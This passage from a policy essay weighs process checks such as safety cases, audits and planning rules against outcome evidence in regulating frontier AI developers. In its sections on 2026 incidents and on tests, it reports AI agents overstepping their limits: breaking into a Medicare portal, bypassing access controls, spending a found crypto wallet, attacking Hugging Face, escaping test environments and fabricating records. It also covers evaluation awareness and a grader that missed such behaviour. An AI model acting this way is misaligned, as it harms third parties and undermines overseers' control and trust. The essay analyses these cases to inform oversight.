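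A public record gives critics something to object to but doesn't require anyone to reply, so Martino Lena's proposal would work best alongside a duty to answer objections.

### When incidents contradict the report

A regulator can also test a process against minor outcomes without waiting for a disaster. Suppose a developer's risk report predicts two reportable incidents a year, and seven occur. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number of 2:

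P(7 or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045

That is about 0.5%, or one year in 220. Seven incidents would be about 30 times as likely if the true rate were five a year. The regulator can conclude that the process behind the report probably produced a bad estimate, but not that the developer lied, or even that the model is dangerous.

So the regulator defers less. If it had only been checking that the developer followed its framework, it now tests the reasoning. It asks the developer for an explanation, lets outsiders challenge it, and runs its own assessment if the explanation fails. If the developer's predictions then prove accurate for a few years, the regulator can go back to lighter checks.

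The incidents may well have an innocent explanation. If twice as many people used the model as expected, the developer should have predicted four incidents, and seven or more would occur in about 11% of years. One fault might also have caused several of the incidents, in which case they weren't independent. Or the developer might have searched harder for incidents than before, which is a good reason for the regulator to start with questions rather than a fine.

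Good results can be suspicious too. If a developer's estimate of two incidents a year is right, a year without any would happen about 14% of the time, so one such year means little. Two in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, and would suggest that the developer's estimate was too pessimistic or that it isn't finding its incidents.

If a developer can't predict minor incidents, regulators have little reason to believe what it says about catastrophes. But a developer that passes this check might still be wrong about catastrophes, because they could have quite different causes.

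### What makes lying unprofitable

All these checks assume that the developer reports honestly. If it will keep its gain even when caught, and cares only about money, it has a reason to tell the truth only when:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

Suppose a false report lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million. If the regulator detects one false report in ten, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the regulator detected every false report.

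Better detection reduces the penalty the regulator needs. If closer audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, any penalty above $100 million would be enough. A second-level audit might cost only about $1 million, but its designers don't expect it to catch sophisticated fraud, so the regulator might need something closer to a third-level audit. The auditor has to face a penalty too. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

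Ayres and Braithwaite found that many executives obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, but also recognise that some offences are too lucrative to deter. If a regulator can't make the penalty large enough, it has to remove the opportunity by restricting the model or the company's licence.

### Secrecy, delay and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Model weights are worth stealing, and test answers about biological weapons might help someone build one. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows a solution from company mergers, where a few outsiders examine confidential material in an isolated workspace and accept legal penalties for leaks.

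New tools can also hide a developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues present a prototype that does this even if the two sides don't trust each other. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so this was an easier case than a flagship model would be. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that this kind of confidential computing still requires trust in the hardware's designer and manufacturer.

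These methods work better for test results than for arguments. A critic who wants to know why a developer chose a threshold needs to read internal documents, and a sealed computer can't replace that. A reasonable compromise would be to give full access to a few vetted reviewers with different interests, and to publish their objections and the developer's replies with the dangerous details removed. Fewer people could then object, so the developer's reasoning would deserve somewhat less deference than if it had survived an open challenge.

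Delay is a more serious objection for a company in a race, though a few weeks' delay is a benefit if the model is dangerous. The review of DeepMind's case took three months part-time, but the same people could have done it full-time in about three weeks. A regulator could also review the slow-changing parts of a company, such as how it makes safety decisions, once or twice a year, and examine only what is new at each release. Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest design admits only one public-interest group to each negotiation, partly to keep decisions quick, but objections would still need deadlines.

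Cost seems the weakest of the three objections, because a $1 million audit is a small expense for a frontier developer. The critics need money more, and Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to fund weaker parties so that they can hire technical experts. A right to object is of little use to a group that can't understand the evidence. But money won't immediately create more experts, so a regulator that demanded the strictest audits from everyone now would probably get bad ones.

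### The loudest objectors

Opening the process to critics could give power to whoever complains most. A rival developer might object to delay a competitor, and a campaign group might oppose every release because conflict attracts donors. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

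Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups are often unreasonable because they have been shut out. In their model, a group that can't see whether a firm is cheating does best to attack it regardless. With good information, the group can save its attacks for firms that cheat. They also expect a group that is included in the talks to prefer negotiating a result to losing in court.

The evidence on whether outside involvement weakens enforcement is mixed. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found that enforcement worked less well where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is bad. Other studies of workplace safety suggested that workers' representatives were more often weak or disorganised than overzealous.

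A contested review gives objectors less power than full tripartism does, because they can demand an answer but can't block a release. The decider could require objectors to identify the premise they dispute and their evidence against it. A rival's objection might then be useful, since few people know more about how a frontier model can fail, and the developer would have to answer the argument whatever the rival's motive. A well-funded group can still wear down the decider by filing 50 plausible objections while a poorer group files a single good one. Public funding for the poorer group would help, as would a rule letting the decider combine similar objections, but someone would still have to judge which objections matter.

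## Whether outcomes can be observed in time

To judge developers by their results, a regulator must see enough results before the worst harm happens. Whether it can depends mostly on how common the harm is. Car crashes are common enough to count within months, but disasters with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year are far too rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. Assume that every run has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and that the runs are independent. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, statisticians usually ask how high it could be and still give a clean record 5% of the time:

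(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. A system that fails once in 150 runs on average would still complete 300 runs without a failure about 13% of the time.

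Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They started from the American death rate in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They then worked out how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe:

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

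A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. That is about 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone couldn't show the cars were safe before they went on sale.

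### Driverless cars ten years later

By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes that nobody has died. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries in its published data, and explains that it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths alone.

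Waymo has driven far enough for its injury crashes to be compared with those of human drivers. Its figures imply that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes in which someone was hurt. Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. A difference that large can be detected quickly. Over 2 million miles, Waymo's cars average 1.3 such crashes. Drivers with the human crash rate would average about 7.5, and would have one or none only about 0.5% of the time.

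Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes what other researchers need to repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million earlier Waymo miles in four markets. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, though their rate was higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

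Regulators of frontier AI have no evidence as convenient as crash data for self-driving cars. Miles driven measure a car's exposure to risk, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Minor and fatal crashes also share many causes. A car that fails to notice pedestrians may injure one and kill another, so a lower injury rate is decent evidence of a lower death rate.

Even so, Waymo doesn't use this record to approve new software. It pools the miles from many releases because each release has too few on its own. It decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, with the help of a safety case, and later uses the crash data to check whether that process works.

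### Waiting for a catastrophe

A model-year is one AI model in use for one year. Suppose a regulator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 per model-year:

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 clean model-years

If 100 frontier models were in use at any time, this would take 300 years. The invented safety case from Buhl and colleagues, with its limit of one in ten million a year, would need 30 million clean years. A single clean model-year rules out only annual risks above 95%, and ten rule out only those above 26%. (The 3/n shortcut fails for such short records, so these limits come from the full equation.)

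A developer might count each conversation with its model as a trial, but this does not lower the limit on the risk for a whole year, because it reduces the limit per trial and increases the number of trials by the same factor. If a model had a billion conversations last year without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the risk below about 3 in a billion per conversation. Over another billion conversations next year, that limit still allows for three catastrophes.

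Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for safety-critical software, such as an airliner's flight controls. If engineers begin with no idea of the failure rate and the software then runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s is:

t ÷ (t + s)

After one clean year, the chance of another is one half. A 99.99% chance of a clean year would require 9,999 clean years first. Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether evidence of good engineering could compensate for a short record. They thought that combining it with test results would help, but not nearly enough. So the weakness of a short clean record doesn't by itself make a developer's documents more believable.

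Regulators do usually begin with some idea of the risk. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, as the developer argues, or 5%, as a critic argues. A year passes without a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the developer is right becomes:

0.9999 ÷ (0.9999 + 0.95) ≈ 51.3%

The table continues the calculation, assuming that the risk stays the same from year to year.

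| Clean years in a row | Probability that the developer is right | Chance that a 5% annual risk would have caused a catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 30 | 82% | 79% |
| 58 | 95% | 95% |

An official who wanted to be 95% sure that the developer was right would have to wait 58 years. If the critic was right, a catastrophe would very probably happen before then. A single catastrophe in the first year would raise the official's confidence in the critic from 50% to 99.8%, but the regulator would already have failed to prevent it. When reviewers cite a few weeks of public use without a major incident, they have fair evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about catastrophes.

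### Models that change

These calculations are generous to the developer because they assume identical, independent trials. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the old model's clean record may not apply to the new one. After its 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic simulated a similar situation and measured how often each model did something severely harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 82%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, Opus 4.8's rate would have been a poor predictor of Mythos 5's, which was more than double.

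The way people use models changes too. A more capable model gets longer tasks and wider permissions, so it encounters situations its predecessor never did. Uses of a model also aren't independent trials, because every copy has the same flaws. If a model would do serious damage if given the opportunity, a million requests for recipes and spreadsheets wouldn't reveal it.

An AI developer changes more slowly than its models. If several of its models in a row have escaped from poorly isolated test environments, a regulator has learned something about how the developer runs its tests that will probably still be relevant to the next model.

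### The incidents of 2026

Lesser incidents happen more often than catastrophes, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. An incident is also more informative than a year without one. For example, a single escape disproves a developer's claim that its test environments are sealed off from the internet, which a year without escapes could not prove.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of other unauthorised actions by its models, and by mid-October it had published 19. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

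In late June, a model came across the details of a cryptocurrency wallet during a test. Its reasoning addressed whether it had permission to use the wallet and described the funds as "effectively abandoned", and it then made a payment. OpenAI found out in September. In another case, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader marked some of its answers correct. A regulator could learn from this that the grader wasn't reliably catching such behaviour, which may matter more for future models than the download itself.

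A breach by an AI agent can take months to detect and report, as happened with an Australian health portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The government didn't notice. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that the agency responsible for Medicare checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days later.

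OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. It said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable, but the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

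Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another 29 before it sent the email. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened only the 29 days, because OpenAI couldn't report the breach before finding it.

The incident that Anthropic's first scan missed went unnoticed for even longer, from January to August. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found this last incident only while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR.

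Anthropic's later and much wider scan found no others as severe, which is reassuring, but less so than the size of the scan suggests. Suppose the method catches only half of all such incidents. It would still catch all four known ones, as it did, about 6% of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The 95% lower limit on the scan's detection rate is therefore about 47%, and even that assumes undiscovered incidents are as easy to find as the known ones. A regulator could get a better estimate by having someone hide a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan catches.

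Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After investigating further, it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet and had acted recklessly. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The models involved lacked the safeguards in customers' versions, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A regulator that knew only that a break-in had occurred couldn't have distinguished a faulty network setting from a reckless model. Anthropic needed the transcripts and repeated experiments on its own models to do so.

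### Who tells the regulator

Outsiders do find some incidents. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had been nearly dormant for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had written to the site and that the company acknowledged it hadn't disclosed this. OpenAI later explained that it hadn't considered the episode a security incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test the institute had run.

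In these cases, the agents left public traces or outsiders ran the test. When a model misbehaves inside the developer's own systems, or its victim doesn't notice, the regulator usually hears about it from the developer or not at all. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can propose a case for publication under OpenAI's disclosure framework, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that when OpenAI published its first six reports in September, it warned that they weren't a full account of known cases or a measure of how often misalignment occurs.

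This makes it hard to compare companies by counting incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably has more to do with how much each company publishes than with how badly its models behave. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

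A count of incidents is more useful if the regulator also knows how many transcripts the company searched, which ones it left out, how long incidents went unnoticed, and how much the models were used. Australia's experience suggests that regulators should also give companies a better way to submit reports than a public inbox.

### Tests that stand in for outcomes

Because outcomes are slow to appear and hard to observe, regulators rely on tests instead, and companies can learn to do well on a test without achieving the outcome it is meant to measure. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash discuss the scandal in *The Law of the Test* (2017) and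 argue that a performance standard depends on the test used to enforce it, because companies have an incentive to pass the test.

Researchers caught the discrepancy by fitting instruments to ordinary cars and driving them on public roads, which measured the outcome directly instead of through a poor substitute.

An AI model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, even if nobody at the company intends it. OpenAI found that, as training went on, several of its models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or supervised. Punishing a company for fraud deters engineers from rigging tests, but it does much less to prevent a tendency that appears during training and that the company itself would like to remove.

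When OpenAI compared models' behavior in tests and in real use, it found that models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests made these models look worse than they were, while the obvious fear is that models behave well in tests and badly in use. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a regulator could have used the scores to rank models but not to estimate how often they would misbehave.

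Anthropic's simulations raise a similar problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was fake. They might have behaved better on the real internet, or they might have convinced themselves that it was fake too, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic says it is unsure how far the results apply outside the simulation.

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write its own. For GPT-5.4, the company recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Across several models, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000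 might appear as 15 or as about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The new method was also harder for models to recognise as a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify examples, the model labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but gave that label to only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. These results are encouraging for regulators, because a developer that publishes its predictions before release can't revise them later without being noticed. But someone has to check the predictions against real conversations, which the developer holds. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, whereas outside evaluators generally can't see what a model says to other people.

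OpenAI tested how well outsiders could use the method without private data by running it on 100,000 public conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For common kinds of misbehaviour, that may be accurate enough for an independent body to notice when a developer's estimate is far too low.

The method doesn't help with catastrophes. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service with a billion conversations a year would have about 100 such failures a year.

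To find such rare failures, OpenAI uses other AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. A search like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in use. If the search finds nothing, the regulator needs the developer's account of how it searched to judge how thorough the search was.

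## Whether documented processes make systems safer

A regulator that can't wait for outcomes has to rely at least partly on developers' own procedures. That makes sense only if requiring a company to plan for its risks changes what the company does. Most of the evidence on this comes from factories and food plants. When Coglianese and Crum argue for planning rules in AI, they cite one study of toxic chemicals and one of food poisoning, and add that good results are never guaranteed.

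### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

In the early 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring industrial plants to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the effect on about 31,000 plants, using the releases that plants report to a national inventory. Reported releases were falling across the country anyway, by 45% between 1988 and 1995 according to O'Rourke, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have given the states credit for a national trend. Bennear compared two changes instead:

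effect of the rule = change at plants that had to plan − change at plants that did not

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants required to plan cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) puts the reduction at 30%, but reports that the difference had disappeared once the rules had been in force for six years.

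The effect may have faded because managers made the cheap improvements first and then treated the plan as paperwork. But the study measured a gap between two groups, which could also have closed because the group without the rules caught up. In that case the rules brought improvements forward by a few years, which is still a benefit. Only the first explanation is a reason to expect planning rules in AI to lose their effect.

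The data have weaknesses too. Plants estimate their own releases, and officials inspected only about 3% of plants a year. A plant that uses less than a set amount of a chemical can stop reporting it, so its recorded releases fall to zero even if it still releases some. The data also count a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of something that causes cancer.

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, followed more than 7,100 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found a smaller effect. After a state adopted a pollution-prevention programme, average releases fell by about 12%, ranging from 24% in states that acted early to 5% in states that acted late. Advice and education worked best. Many of the programmes offered technical advice or grants rather than requiring plans, so the study isn't a direct check on Bennear's result.

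Bui's findings on penalties are more relevant to AI. Fining plants that failed to report made little difference overall, but reported releases did fall for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Reported releases tended to rise after filing fees, perhaps because plants had changed how they reported rather than how much they polluted. A regulator who saw only the reports couldn't have told which had changed, and the same problem applies to AI incident counts.

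Coglianese and Nash reviewed other attempts to improve firms' management and found mixed results. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system reported better results on energy use, recycling and spills than those without one, but not on other measures. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and reduced their pollution, but many of the reductions came before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such methods deserve more use but are too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

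Toxic chemicals may also be an unusually favourable case, because plants save money when they use less of them. Many participants at the conference behind Coglianese and Nash's paper thought the largest environmental gains required big investments or a change of business strategy, and doubted that planning rules alone would produce either. Delaying a frontier model is much more like making a big investment than like reducing chemical use.

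### Planning to make safer juice

Minor and Parrett's (2017) study of food poisoning, *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, measures harm more directly. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a rule that made juice producers identify and control the hazards in their production, much as meat plants do. Minor and Parrett used official records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008, compared changes in the same way as Bennear, and estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They also found that its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

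Officials can count illnesses without relying on the producer's paperwork, which makes this stronger evidence than a fall in self-reported pollution. But the FDA's advisers had recommended hazard planning together with a performance standard, as Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* explains. The standard was a "5-log reduction", meaning that treatment had to cut the number of dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000:

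10⁵ = 100,000, so at most one microbe in 100,000 survives

The plan and a measurable target together therefore prevented the 462 to 508 illnesses, and nobody knows how many the plan would have prevented alone. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safety framework whose safeguards had to stop a fixed share of attacks, which California doesn't require.

Not everyone thinks food planning rules have worked. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* describes failures in the three earlier hazard-planning rules and cites a study that found a rule's costs could "plausibly exceed" its benefits. That finding conflicts with Minor and Parrett's view of the costs but not with their count of illnesses, since a rule can reduce illness and still cost too much.

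### How a plan becomes paperwork

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) reviewed research on planning rules and found that they were associated with lower risk in some settings, but that their effect on behaviour was hard to sustain. People in the offshore oil industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for one form of this decline, in which extensive records of a management system have little to do with how anyone works.

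A study of planning rules for hazardous chemicals found that some small firms moved chemicals off-site to get below the threshold for regulation. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule increased the danger. An AI developer could similarly move a risky model into the category its framework covers least.

Regulators have responded in opposite ways. The American pipeline regulator first let operators tailor their plans, then added detailed requirements because it was concerned about some operators' safety and the rules had been ambiguous. Britain's offshore regulator kept its requirements general because it feared that firms given detailed instructions would stop taking responsibility for safety. The British approach needs a large expert staff to examine each company's safety case before work starts and to check later that the company follows it, which requires watching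 people work, not just looking at equipment.

### A safe aircraft on paper

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the aircraft's safety case about 18 months before the fire, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

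The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why the safety case had missed the danger. According to his report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) traced how that assumption spoiled the analysis. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and didn't tell its customer how much work remained. It examined the risk of fire near the hot pipe but rated it tolerable. The ministry's team and QinetiQ didn't check the work properly. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and nobody drew the right conclusion from that. Haddon-Cave concluded that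 a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that a safety case can be worthless, but it also counts against relying on past results. The aircraft's long record of safe flight was outcome evidence, and because of it people believed the analysis was a formality. But a fire can require an unusual combination of faults that may not occur in 30 years of flying.

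The Nimrod's engineers were also writing a safety case for an aircraft that had existed for decades, so any serious finding would have been expensive to act on. The same problem affects the AI safety cases that Feakins and her colleagues criticised for being written after the model was built. A developer that finds a weak step in its argument a week before launch can add a filter or postpone the launch, but it can't easily retrain the model.

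Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases" rather than abolishing them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the principles, which include being succinct, proportionate, easy to understand and "home-grown". Being home-grown seems the most important for AI, because if consultants or an AI model write the case, the engineers may never work through the reasoning that would have alarmed them.

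### Do safety cases invite wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself causes part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she points out that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, a tendency called confirmation bias. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded. In her view, a separate safety analysis adds something because the analysts instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

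A simple calculation illustrates why this matters to a regulator. Suppose half of all systems are safe enough, and 95% of those would receive a favourable safety case. If the writers look mainly for support, perhaps 80% of the unsafe systems would receive one as well. After reading a favourable case, the regulator should believe the system is safe with probability:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

In a hypothetical example, a safety case raises a regulator's confidence that a system is safe from 50% to only 54%, however long and well argued it is. If the writers had searched hard for flaws and only 20% of unsafe systems got through, that confidence would be about 83%. In any such calculation, the value of the case depends on how often an unsafe system would fail to get one.

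Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. In *Are 'Safety Cases' Working?* (2008), Tim Kelly, a British engineer who did much to develop the method, had already described cases that sat unread on a shelf and others that merely made excuses for a design nobody was willing to change. He proposed writing and reviewing them better. Defenders can also point out that confirmation bias affects every kind of safety assessment, including an inspector's checklist, and that a written argument at least lets critics see which assumptions to attack. The search for defeaters in DeepMind's safety case was an attempt to give the analysts the goal Leveson recommends, which is to show that the system is unsafe.

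That reply is reasonable, but it depends on someone actually challenging the safety case. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod but didn't do the job. So a regulator can't take much comfort from a safety case having a reviewer or a column for objections.

Leveson also complained that people who recommended safety cases mostly offered opinions and little data on whether they worked. There is still no good estimate of how many accidents safety cases prevent. The United Kingdom required them for offshore oil and gas after 167 workers died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Citing work that Bennear published in 2015, about 27 years after the disaster, *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* concluded that it was still too early to measure how well planning rules control offshore risks compared with other methods.

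The National Academies explain that the rarity of major accidents is only one reason it is hard to tell whether safety rules work. Most companies had some safety management before the rules, so a regulator can credit the rules only with what they added. Drilling companies also work in several countries. If a British company already writes safety cases at home, a new American planning rule may change little on its American rigs, and comparing the two countries would then make the rule look useless.

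Safety cases could be quite effective without anyone being able to prove it. This will also be true of safety cases for frontier AI, where there are even fewer companies to compare.

### Approving the company instead of the product

In 2017 the FDA started a pilot called Software Precertification, which was close to what some AI developers would like. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, but its makers may update it every few weeks, and traditional review of each new product is slow. Under the pilot, the agency would appraise the developer, and a company that passed could then market lower-risk software with a shorter review or none.

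Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The FDA planned to judge them on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether they had a "proactive culture". In exchange for a lighter review, the companies would monitor how their products performed in use and share what they learned. A company could lose its status if its results were bad, so the scheme relied on outcomes as well as process.

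Critics asked how the FDA would measure any of this. In 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith also asked what legal authority it had for the pilot. American law required the FDA to decide whether a device was reasonably safe and effective, and had no category for a trusted developer. The agency tried to run the pilot through its existing route for new kinds of device, but this limited what it could test.

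The pilot ended in 2022. The FDA concluded that it couldn't put the approach into practice unless Congress changed the law, but it still thought software needed a new kind of regulation.

The scheme ended for legal reasons, so its end isn't evidence that good companies make unsafe products. But after five years the agency still couldn't show that a company's score predicted the safety of its software. To find out, it would have had to score many companies, let them release products, and compare the scores with later recalls and injuries. The nine volunteers were too few for that, and too similar, since most were large and well known. Frontier AI has even fewer developers, so a regulator that wanted to precertify them would probably never be able to validate its appraisal.

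### Judging people by method or by result

Psychologists have tested a smaller version of the question by telling people in advance that they will have to either justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability).

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates had participants make probability judgments and held them accountable for either their process or their outcomes. Process accountability tended to improve calibration, the degree to which events people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Outcome accountability tended to make the judgments noisier. A plausible explanation is that people who are told to get the right answer aren't told how, so the pressure makes them worry instead of reason better.

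Those were short laboratory tasks. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a forecasting tournament that lasted ten months and found something different. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to one of four groups:

| Group | What the forecasters had to answer for |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Process | How well they reasoned |
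| Outcome | How accurate their forecasts were |
| Hybrid | Both |

In a forecasting tournament, forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't. Those judged on their outcomes made more accurate forecasts than those judged on their process, and the gap grew as the tournament went on. But forecasters who had to explain their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others become more accurate. A hybrid group, held accountable for both, forecast more accurately than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

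Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Forecasters in a long tournament find out repeatedly whether they were right. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. A forecast of 80% then scores:

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens

(0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not

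Lower is better. People can learn little from one question, since a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong a fifth of the time. Over many questions, luck mostly averages out, and they can see which of their habits work.

A regulator could likewise use outcome accountability for anything an AI developer can predict often, such as how frequently a model will take an unauthorised action. Developers get no such feedback on catastrophes, so there the regulator would have to ask for good reasoning. It could also ask for an explanation in both cases, because other developers might learn from it. But the people studied were individuals making forecasts, often with nothing to gain from a biased answer. A company deciding whether to release a product worth billions has much stronger reasons to produce a respectable justification for what it already wants to do.

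### What AI developers have promised

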